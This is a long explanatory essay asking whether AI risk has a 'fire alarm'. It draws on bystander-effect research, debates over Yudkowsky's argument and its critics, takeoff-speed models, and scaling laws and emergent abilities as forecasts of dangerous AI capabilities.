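# Is there a fire alarm for AI risk? Warning thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

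## What is meant by saying that AI risk has no fire alarm?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) risk, a fire alarm is a signal that shows everyone at once that it is time to act and that nobody will look foolish for acting. The metaphor comes from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI safety researcher, who argued that no such signal will precede artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can do. The same worry applies to narrower skills that may arrive earlier, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. The claim is about how people respond to evidence of danger, which may be plentiful in either case, and it starts from a 1960s psychology experiment.

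### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published a study in which students filled in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came in through a wall vent. Some students were alone. Others sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who posed as participants. According to a Macmillan social psychology textbook, the assistants looked up briefly at the smoke and went back to their forms. The remaining students sat in groups of three, and none of them knew the smoke was staged.

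Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. Only 10 per cent of those with the two passive actors did, and the others stayed put even as the room grew hazy. Somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups of three (38 per cent), according to *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier blog post by Yudkowsky.

The 38 per cent figure for groups is worse than it looks, because any of the three members could have reported the smoke. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone (75 per cent), and had decided independently, more than 98 per cent of groups would have reported it (1 − 0.25³). Under the same assumption of independence, a group rate of 38 per cent means that each person's chance of reporting fell to about 15 per cent. With only eight groups, the true rate could be somewhat different, but luck alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

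Psychologists usually give two reasons for such behaviour. One is diffusion of responsibility: each person hopes that someone else will take on the burden of acting, and everyone shares the blame if nobody does. This fits another of Darley and Latané's experiments, in which participants in separate rooms heard a fellow student apparently having a seizure. Everyone who believed they were the only listener tried to help, 85 per cent of them before the seizure ended. Of those who believed that four others were listening, 31 per cent had tried by then. The listeners could not see one another, so they could not have been misled by how calm the others looked.

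In the smoke-filled room, a student who was unsure about the smoke glanced at the other two to see how they were reacting. They looked calm because they were also unsure and did not want to seem panicky while they glanced around. This is pluralistic ignorance, which can happen without anyone being stupid or callous. People worry privately but stay calm in public, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

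### Common knowledge, and why people obey a bell

Common knowledge would have broken the deadlock. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, define it for two people, Ed and Sally. Both know a thing, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. With private knowledge, both know the thing, but neither knows that the other does. In an office example from *Analysis of the cognitive processes involved in creating and sustaining cooperative group activity*, a single announcement turns private knowledge into common knowledge. Everyone knows that the boss will be late, but nobody knows that the others know. When someone announces it, the staff learn nothing new about the boss, but each now knows that the others know, and they can act on it together.

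No one can work through an endless list of who knows what, so De Freitas and colleagues propose that people take a shortcut and treat an event that everyone visibly witnesses as simply "out there". In one of their two studies, 57 participants watched cartoons of two library guards who both see a student spill coffee, then judged whether one guard had reason to believe a statement with eighteen layers of "she knows that he knows". When the guards had seen the spill in plain view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants agreed. When each had seen it from behind a bookshelf, 17.5 per cent did. The second figure should have been zero, so some people mistake something each person knows privately for common knowledge.

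The difference affects what people are willing to risk. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) offered participants a joint venture that would pay off only if a partner also joined. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker had broadcast the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners or each had learned the payoffs separately.

Yudkowsky used the same idea to explain why fire alarms work. An alarm is much weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Most alarms are drills or faults, and Yudkowsky could not recall one that had turned out to be a real fire. Yet people hesitate when they see smoke and leave when they hear an alarm. He argued that the alarm makes it socially safe to react, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

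One can put this as an inequality. A person gets up and leaves when

p × H > C + E

where p is the probability of a fire, H the harm that leaving would avert, C the time and effort it costs, and E the embarrassment of making a fuss over nothing. Smoke under the door raises p a great deal. The bell raises p rather less, but it brings E close to zero. On Yudkowsky's reading, people who hesitate believe that p is too low when the real obstacle is E.

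The experiment does not quite establish this. A student sitting with two calm companions has an audience, so E is larger than for a student alone, but the companions' calm is also some evidence that there is no fire. Company may therefore have lowered p as well as raising E, and the reporting rates cannot separate the two effects. Everyone in the room could already see the smoke, but the students lacked common knowledge that it called for action. A fire bell supplies that knowledge partly because people have practised leaving at the sound of it since they were at school. A new kind of signal would lack this advantage because nobody would have practised responding to it.

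Yudkowsky expects every sign that AGI is near to be open to dispute, so he thinks none will work like a fire alarm and make it common knowledge that it is time to act.

### How the psychology has held up

The argument relies on a small experiment from 1968 whose finding has generally held up, though the strength of the effect depends on the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 independent results from the 1960s to 2010, covering more than 7,700 participants. It found that the presence of others made people less likely to help, with an overall effect size of g = −0.35. This is a difference of 0.35 standard deviations between groups, conventionally considered between small and medium. The effect was weaker when participants saw the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when the risk of stepping in was physical. It was also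 weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing, which suggests that the 10 per cent figure from the smoke-filled room shows the effect near its strongest.

Fischer and colleagues attribute the role of danger to reduced ambiguity, since people recognise a dangerous emergency as real more quickly and clearly. *The bystander phenomenon revisited* (Jarrett, 2005) describes an earlier experiment by Fischer's team that shows this pattern. The researchers told 86 participants that they were watching a live video feed of strangers meeting in the next room. In the third clip, a man became abusive and then violent towards a woman. When the man was scrawny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help, against 6 per cent of those sitting beside someone who shrugged and declined to get involved. When he was huge, the figures were 44 and 40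 per cent. These percentages are rough because each condition had only about twenty people, but the passive companion plainly had much less influence when the man was huge.

Street footage gives a similar result. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) coded 219 public conflicts recorded by surveillance cameras in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, and on average 3.76 people did. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would help by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6. The study defined help broadly enough to include a calming gesture, but the footage was silent, so the coders must have missed people who only shouted.

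Some researchers draw strong conclusions from this work. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review, holds that getting bystanders to intervene is not the key problem in serious emergencies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of the people who witnessed that killing, goes too far in citing the 2011 meta-analysis as proof that the bystander effect does not hold at all for violent or dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues reported that the effect was weaker under danger, and that it disappeared or reversed only in certain dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues point out that their study of street footage did not test whether a person is less likely to help in company than alone. They measured whether anyone helped, with about sixteen bystanders present on average, and fewer than a quarter of those bystanders did anything.

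The results from the smoke-filled room and the street are easy to reconcile. If sixteen bystanders each had only the 15 per cent chance of acting implied by the groups of three, and decided independently, at least one would still act about nine times in ten. People in a crowd do not decide independently, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how help can be reliable even when most people are reluctant to act, provided one helper is enough.

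Another result from the cameras bears more directly on alarms. Marie Lindegaard and colleagues, summarising a 2021 study for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), report that bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene once the parties to a conflict showed aggression. Kicks and weapons drew people in no more than aggressive gestures did, so bystanders were responding to the change from no danger to visible danger. When danger is less obvious, a crowd can even change how serious the situation seems. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026) cites a study in which people judged milder violence to be less serious when the scene contained more passengers.

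The later research narrows Yudkowsky's premise without overturning it. Company inhibits people mainly while the danger is ambiguous, so the premise's relevance to AI depends largely on whether the danger will be ambiguous, like haze in a waiting room, or obvious, like a punch. The incentives may also differ. A street fight is close to what game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's action suffices and everyone would prefer that someone else act. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues, 2016) uses this to predict that people will shirk when they think others feel compelled to help. Publicity could then make each person less likely to act. Many responses to AI risk instead require several parties to act together. A company that holds back a powerful model on its own may lose ground to its rivals, so holding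 back makes sense only if the others do it too, and common knowledge helps them coordinate. All these experiments concern strangers deciding within minutes. Applying the results to firms and governments that deliberate for years is an analogy, though arguably a fair one.

### Forecast, detector and signal

The complaint that AI has no fire alarm can mean that any of three things is missing. The first is a forecast that a danger is coming, such as a surveyor's report that a building's wiring will probably fail within five years. The second is a detector that shows the danger has arrived, such as a smoke sensor. The third is a signal that people act on together, such as a fire bell.

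An ordinary fire alarm joins the sensor to the bell in one system, so the metaphor tends to blur the two, but either can exist without the other. A sensor may be wired only to a panel in the caretaker's office, where one person sees the light and has to decide whether to alert anyone else. Someone can also ring a bell by hand in a building with no sensor, and people will leave. Forecasts and detectors differ in lead time, the time between a warning and the moment the danger is present. A surveyor's forecast may give the owners years, whereas a sensor gives the occupants minutes, which is enough time to leave the building but not to rewire it.

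Yudkowsky's thesis is mainly about the signal, although his reasons for it also draw on the difficulty of forecasting. We could have good forecasts and good tests of AI systems and still have no signal. The sections below look more closely at his argument, then discuss forecasts, detectors and signals in that order.

A *dangerous capability* is a skill of an AI system that could cause or greatly assist large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Having the skill does not in itself harm anyone. A locksmith who can open any front door, for example, could use the same skill to let in an owner who has lost a key or to rob the house.

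A *capability threshold* is a level of such a skill, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards or other measures are supposed to follow. Motorcycle licensing works like this in many countries, where riders need a further test for motorcycles above a certain engine power. A *red line* is stricter because it marks a capability, behaviour or use that the parties agree in advance must not occur, so crossing it is already a breach.

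An *indicator* is a quantity or event that people track to see how close a threshold is. For example, if a town has decided to close its riverside road when the river reaches a certain mark on a bridge pier, the water level is an indicator.

A *warning shot*, finally, is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to prevent a worse one. For example, if a pan of oil catches fire and blackens the kitchen wall, the fire is a warning shot whether the family buys an extinguisher or repaints the wall and carries on as before. A warning shot works as a fire alarm only if the people who see it also know that the others take it as a reason to act.

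## Is the argument that no alarm will come sound?

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argues against putting off work on AGI safety until some event shows that AGI is near, a plan he thought many AI researchers were following without stating it. That plan needs a sign that comes early enough to be useful and that other people accept as a reason to act. He gave good reasons to doubt that a clear sign will come early, but his case that people will never agree to act on an unclear one is weaker.

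### Inventions that looked decades away

He argued first that inventions often look decades away a few years before they arrive, even to the people who are about to make them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he ran one.

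The Wright story is broadly right, but its details are uncertain. The figure of fifty years comes from Wilbur's own confession, which Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* reproduces without a source. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* dates the confession to 1908, seven years after the remark. In Time magazine's version, he predicted that men would not fly for a thousand years. In either version, he made the remark soon after a miserable summer of glider trials at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The brothers' new glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and a crash had split Wilbur's forehead. The remark sounds more like an outburst than a forecast. The trials discouraged Wilbur, who knew the most, but impressed visitors who knew less, among them the engineer Octave Chanute, because one glide of 386 feet had set an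 American record.

Wilbur added in his confession that he had avoided all predictions ever since, which was not quite true. In a letter of January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he still predicted that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also made fun of three aviation enthusiasts who had predicted two years earlier that somebody in France would outdo the Wrights within three months.

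The physicist Leo Szilard told the Fermi story years afterwards. In his account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. The number matches Yudkowsky's, but the moral is different, because Fermi gave a usable probability and Rabi thought it high enough to worry about. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi later put net power from fission fifty years off, but admitted he had lost the citation.

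People retell these stories because the forecasts failed. Yudkowsky conceded that others had said "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years away. He argued that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is near or fifty years away. The anecdotes show that even the best-placed people in a field can think a near invention is far off, but not how often they do. The failed three-month prediction shows that people also expect things too soon.

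### Peak knowledge and better tools

In October 1903 a New York Times editorial writer guessed that a working flying machine might take from one million to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later, as IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* points out. The writer was judging by what an educated outsider could see. Yudkowsky's next premise is that an outsider's knowledge is a poor guide to when an invention will arrive, because the timing depends on the people with the best ideas and the latest results. When Fermi's reactor started up at the University of Chicago in 1942, a physicist outside the project could still have thought a working reactor was decades away.

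This seems right, and it means that an outsider's calm is weak evidence about what a leading AI laboratory is close to achieving. But it also limits the conclusion, because insiders can sometimes see an event approaching. Fermi knew the reactor was coming a few months before it ran. In such cases, the public lacks only the insiders' information, which a company can share or a government can require it to share.

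Yudkowsky's third premise is that better tools make hard tasks easy. He asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything that the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. Researchers at the frontier don't notice this change because they have moved on to harder tasks by then, so their work always feels difficult. Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, when splitting atoms was slow and laborious. An expert who plans to worry once the work stops feeling hard may therefore not worry until after the breakthrough. This is a good argument against relying on how hard the work feels, which is a popular indicator, but it gives no reason to think that AGI is near.

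### What experts could not rule out

At a conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One named a robot that could put away the contents of a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored between 50 and 60 per cent. Within months a paper reported about 70 per cent, which was closer to the predicted limit but still below it when Yudkowsky wrote.

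He concluded that most confident claims that AGI is distant were not based on a model, since anyone who could use a model to rule things out ten years ahead should easily be able to rule some out two years ahead. This does not quite follow, because a geologist may be sure that a mountain will not erode away in a thousand years without being able to name the next rock to fall. Still, the panellists were making claims about a fast-moving field, and their hesitation suggests that they had not asked themselves what their confidence was based on.

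A survey by Katja Grace and colleagues gives firmer evidence. They questioned 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance within 121 years. Others were asked the same question about every task, and their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance within 44 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

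Part of the 77-year gap may come from the survey's design. Respondents asked about occupations first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, then when a job they expected to last especially long would be, and finally when all jobs would be. Anyone trying to be consistent would then give a later date for all jobs. But the order of the questions would not have shifted the answers of people with a settled view of the future by decades. The result undermines confident forecasts that AGI is near as much as confident forecasts that it is distant. Yudkowsky accepted this, saying that nobody could know AGI was imminent either.

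### A forecast that never shortens

Even a perfect forecaster might be unable to give advance warning. A reader who commented on the essay showed why with the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. Each roll has a 1/20 chance of success, so the expected number of rolls is 20. Earlier rolls don't affect later ones, so the expected wait is still 20 after any number of misses. A perfect forecaster therefore predicts twenty more rolls at the start, after thirty misses, and immediately before the 1 comes up. The forecaster knows in advance that the last of these forecasts will be far too long, but can't correct it.

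An expected wait of twenty rolls can sound safer than it is. The chance of seeing a 1 within the next n rolls is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 10 per cent for two rolls and just over half for fourteen. Suppose that each roll stands for a year and that preparing for the event takes ten years. Someone who starts today has a 40 per cent chance of being too late. Someone who waits five years before starting, because the event is "twenty years away", has a 54 per cent chance. Yudkowsky made the same practical point with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if telescopes showed that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it now.

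Technology may differ from a die because knowledge and equipment accumulate, which can raise the chance of success in a given year. Suppose cards are dealt from a pack of twenty that contains one ace. The chance that the next card is the ace starts at 1/20 and rises with each card dealt until the ace appears, reaching certainty if only one card is left. With n cards left, including the ace, the expected wait is (n + 1)/2 cards, so a correct forecast shortens from 10.5 cards at the start to 5.5 with ten left and 1.5 with two left. Averaged over many games, the forecast just before the ace appears is 5.75 cards, compared with 20 rolls for the die. The ace can still come as a surprise, because in a quarter of games it is among the first five cards, when the forecast is still 8.5 cards or more.

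The card player gets warning by counting the pack. Yudkowsky would reply that AI researchers can't do the same, because after each breakthrough they still won't know how many more they need. A rising chance shortens the forecast only for someone who knows roughly how fast it is rising. The die example shows that even a perfect forecaster can get no warning, but it doesn't show that AI is like the die. That depends on whether something measurable, such as computing power, tracks progress toward the skills that matter.

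### From "arguable" to "ignored"

Yudkowsky concluded that no sign of AGI will serve as an alarm, because every sign will be arguable. That inference is weak, because a fire bell is also arguable evidence of a fire, and people still leave when it rings, largely because of convention and drills. Disputable evidence therefore does not by itself rule out an alarm for AI.

His argument also needs the premise that no convention about AI will take hold, and he gave several reasons for it. Eminent researchers reassure the public by describing how hard their own work is. Past collapses of enthusiasm and funding, known as AI winters, have made people wary of bold claims. Whenever someone proposes a particular alarm, someone else will soon propose a different one. He also cited what he called the law of continued failure. A country that foolishly protects every bank account with a nine-digit number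 will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. By the same reasoning, institutions that dismiss AGI when it is thirty years away will also mishandle a hint that it is five years away.

These claims about how institutions behave may well be true, but ambiguity in the evidence cannot prove them. Institutions can also change, as schools did when they introduced fire drills.

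One of his predictions can now be partly tested. He listed the signs that sceptical researchers said would convince them, including an AI that seemed smart in conversation, and he expected that AGI would already exist by the time that sign appeared. Chatbots now converse fluently, and people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. This supports his view that signs remain open to dispute, though he misjudged how late this one would come.

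### How groups act without a bell

Katja Grace (2021), who led the survey of researchers, replied to the essay at length in *Beyond fire alarms*. She argued that hardly any danger has a fire alarm, fires included, and that groups often manage without one. She did not claim that AGI would have one.

Grace first challenged the idea that fire alarms free people from embarrassment. In a filmed rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment, a participant sitting among calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also sounding. In another film, people kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang, many of them increasingly nervous, but responded very fast when someone in a vest told them to leave. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had wanted to finish their meals. Grace was unsure whether the alarm there rang in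 time to matter. She guessed that alarms work through a mixture of things: they wake people up, make an unbearable noise, let a cautious person point to something other than a private hunch, and carry the authority of whoever wrote the evacuation rules.

Most of these can work gradually. Someone who says "the median researcher in our survey put a 5 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction" can cite a reason for concern even without a fire alarm. Grace thought that groups normally deal with danger through escalating conversation. One person casually asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, a third goes to look, and worry grows or fades with each exchange. She described concern about damage to the ozone layer as developing this way. A few scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their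 hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, also began with a handful of people who were worried about some experiments. Their concern led to a conference at Asilomar in California, though other scientists opposed them throughout.

In the earlier inequality, p × H > C + E, each person who leaves lowers the embarrassment E for those who remain and gives them some reason to raise p. Departures can therefore spread until the room is empty, but they can also stop early. If one person in a group of ten will leave unprompted, another after seeing one person go, another after seeing two, and so on, everyone leaves. If the second person instead needs to see two people go, the first leaves alone and nobody follows, even though the group's level of worry has barely changed. The sociologist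 Mark Granovetter made this point about riots in 1978. A bell is useful because it can prompt people to leave without each of them having to see enough others go first.

Grace also doubted that embarrassment about fear was the whole problem. Walking out of a room invites others to follow, and it is unpleasant if nobody does. She suggested telling the two explanations apart by having people announce "I'm just unreasonably cautious" as they leave. This should make leaving harder if they mainly dread looking afraid, and easier if they mainly dread that nobody will follow. Her intuition was that it would make leaving easier, but she ran no experiment.

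One reader objected that escalating conversation had not prevented the Challenger shuttle disaster, the Chernobyl reactor accident or the poor international response to COVID-19. Grace's argument allows for such failures. She wrote that the process did not look obviously up to the challenge of AI, and in a footnote she suspected that coordinated action would come too late. She and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what to do next. He thought people should act now because no signal will come, while she thought they should correct for a bias towards inaction and keep reading the evidence. She also thought that anyone who believes alarms matter should try to build one, by choosing measurable benchmarks in advance and getting authorities to agree on the response.

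### Physicists who did not wait

The history of the atomic bomb, from which Yudkowsky takes two of his cautionary tales, also contains the best example of people acting without an alarm. Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after reading of Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, and in 1936 he assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938. Within weeks, Szilard urged physicists in New York and Paris to withhold their results from Germany, before anyone had shown that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going.

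Fermi reluctantly agreed to keep fission results secret, but the attempt collapsed when Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published in the spring of 1939. American physicists did organise voluntary censorship of fission papers in 1940, more than two years before Fermi's reactor ran.

So a few well-informed people could act on a chance that Fermi had put at ten per cent, without proof of the danger. But secrecy worked only if every leading group kept it, and in 1939 one refusal broke it. By the time physicists in the United States managed to keep their work secret, the war had made caution acceptable for other reasons. The case supports Grace's view that people can act without an alarm, but also Yudkowsky's view that it is hard for them to act together.

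### Would gradual progress give notice?

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave a different reason to expect warning. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build very powerful AI before anybody builds incredibly powerful AI. He expected the weaker AI to transform the world already, which would make it obvious where things were heading and give governments some time to respond.

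He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy has lately grown at about 3 per cent, which doubles output in a little over twenty years, so the change would be obvious. No four-year doubling has happened yet, and the prediction remains untested by this measure.

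The notice might be short, because statisticians would probably want a year or two of such growth before they trusted it, which could leave only two or three years before the faster doubling began. Christiano warned that people could easily fail to respond well unless they prepared in advance. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A later post on the same blog, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. It discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

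Steady progress can also have sudden effects. A plank that grows by a centimetre a day is useless as a bridge until it reaches the far bank. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* applies this to Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. The model behind it, Opus 4.5, was an ordinary improvement on earlier versions, yet many users felt that it had abruptly become able to automate much of software development. A defender of Christiano can reply that the progress was visible all along. But visible progress gives warning only if people know how much skill a particular danger requires, and they rarely know that in advance.

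World output is also a poor indicator of some dangers. A model could become good enough at breaking into computers to cause a disaster before it noticeably raised economic growth. Christiano's argument gives more reason to expect that evidence will accumulate than that it will accumulate where governments are looking.

### A moment that may not exist

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, think AGI will not arrive at a clear moment that an alarm could mark. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, they contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. They argued that the bomb was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because it changed the world at once, and that neither will be true of AGI. When OpenAI released its o3 model that spring, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI while others saw a marginal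 improvement.

Kapoor and Narayanan sorted definitions of AGI into three kinds and found a flaw in each. Definitions based on effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describe the state of the world, so no laboratory can test for them. Definitions based on whether a system really understands or reasons depend on internal workings that researchers struggle to observe. Definitions based on test scores encourage companies to build systems that pass tests without being useful. They concluded that people could identify AGI meaningfully only in retrospect.

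Yudkowsky would agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that nobody will recognise the moment in advance, but they disagree about whether anything drastic will follow from it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI's effects depend on diffusion, the process by which businesses build products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. Diffusion took decades for electricity and computing. In February 2026 they and Justin Curl applied this reasoning to lawyers in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and argued that AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper. A month earlier, Narayanan had rejected Moravec's paradox as neither true nor useful. The paradox is a popular rule of thumb that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

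Much depends on how AI systems learn to handle awkward cases. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion published in the magazine Asterisk, Narayanan argued that they will often have to learn this by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast they can learn. Ajeya Cotra suggested that skills learned where data is plentiful might transfer to areas where it is scarce. If they transfer well, the need for real-world experience will slow AI systems less.

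Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability, the capacity to solve set tasks, from power, the ability to change the world. People decide how much power to give a system, so no level of capability makes loss of control inevitable. They expect businesses to avoid deploying AI without adequate oversight, and they want regulation to strengthen the incentive to do so where necessary. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that people must lose control as soon as AGI appears, but it works less well against deliberate misuse. A hospital may need years to reorganise around a new system, but a criminal hacking the hospital's computers needs only access to a capable model and has no reason to supervise it cautiously. AGI may therefore be useless as a general warning threshold even if a narrower threshold for hacking is useful.

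Kapoor and Narayanan make one exception to their argument. They accept that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and so speed up further progress, might have some sudden effects. They doubt that it can speed up without limit, but they accept that they could be wrong and call for early warning systems. They argue that a definition of AGI would not work as a warning, because AGI could arrive while recursive self-improvement was still far off, or the other way round.

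## Can scaling laws say when a new skill will appear?

The player in the card example gets warning of the ace by counting the pack. The closest equivalent in AI is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to the computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) used in training. Scaling laws forecast a future model's average error well. To predict a dangerous skill, a forecaster also has to infer the model's score on some task from its error, and then infer real-world danger from that score. Both inferences are much less reliable than the error forecast.

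### From computing power to prediction error

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across a vast collection of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. The model gives a probability to every possible token, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half and zero if it was one. The loss, L, is the average error over a large sample of text.

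Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law, which in slightly different notation is

L = L₀ + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. L₀ is the irreducible error. It remains however large the model becomes, because nobody can know for certain how a stranger's sentence will continue.

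Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D. If a developer divides that computing power optimally between N and D, the avoidable error L − L₀ is proportional to the computing power raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and halving the avoidable error takes about a hundred times as much computing power. The gains are small but regular, so a company can use cheap models to estimate the loss of a very expensive one before paying to train it.

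Even forecasting the loss requires care. The two most influential early studies reached different conclusions about how to divide computing power between parameters and data, and as a result developers trained their models on too little text for a while. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with small experiments to poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million, varying settings such as how far each training step adjusts the parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64, they could see one but not extrapolate well from it, and it became accurate only with 256. Small errors in the fit also grow as the curve extends to larger models. A company can probably trust a loss forecast based on hundreds of careful runs, but an outsider has less reason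 to trust one based on a few published figures.

### Skills that appeared suddenly

In early 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the loss is a poor guide to particular skills. Their example was three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of language models from OpenAI. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The paper compared the loss to a seasonal average, which is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

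A model can learn a new skill with almost no change in its loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing randomly among the ten digits to predicting the right one with certainty. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to zero, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000023, which is too small to notice on a graph.

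A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave such skills their lasting name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. They accepted that scaling curves for loss had held over a more than ten-million-fold range. But on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

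Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how easily people misread scores that stay flat as models grow. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was at fault, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same broad type as GPT-3, with about eight times the computing power, and it scored well above chance, so the skill had needed only more scale.

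Wei and colleagues also studied six tasks on which small models scored near chance. They found that the error on the correct answers was already falling as the models grew, so the models were getting closer to the right answers before their scores improved. Forecasters need to know at what size the scores will start to rise, but the falling error was not enough to predict this.

### Fifty steps in a row

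In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that much of the abruptness came from how researchers scored the tests. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with a long task. Suppose that a task takes 50 steps in a row, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a mistake at one step makes mistakes at other steps neither more nor less likely. The chance of finishing the task is

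p⁵⁰

which is about 0.5 per cent when p is 0.90, 8 per cent when p is 0.95 and 61 per cent when p is 0.99. The model improves by nine percentage points per step and goes from almost never finishing to finishing more often than not. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. Someone who sets the task a hundred times when p is 0.90 has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success at all, and may conclude that the model can't do it.

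Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family. Larger models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when the team marked each sum right or wrong, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. When they kept the strict marking but set many more sums, even the small models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the reported emergent abilities came. More than 92 per cent of these abilities appeared under one of two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The team also deliberately produced the same effect in a simple network that compresses images. The network improved steadily as they enlarged it, but it seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they counted only the images it reconstructed to within a fixed error.

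Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. His paper is more cautious. It leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities and concludes only that some of the reported ones look like products of the analysis. Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that such criticisms deserved discussion but did not convincingly debunk emergence. In 2022 his team had already objected that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps in performance, because they also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose among a few options.

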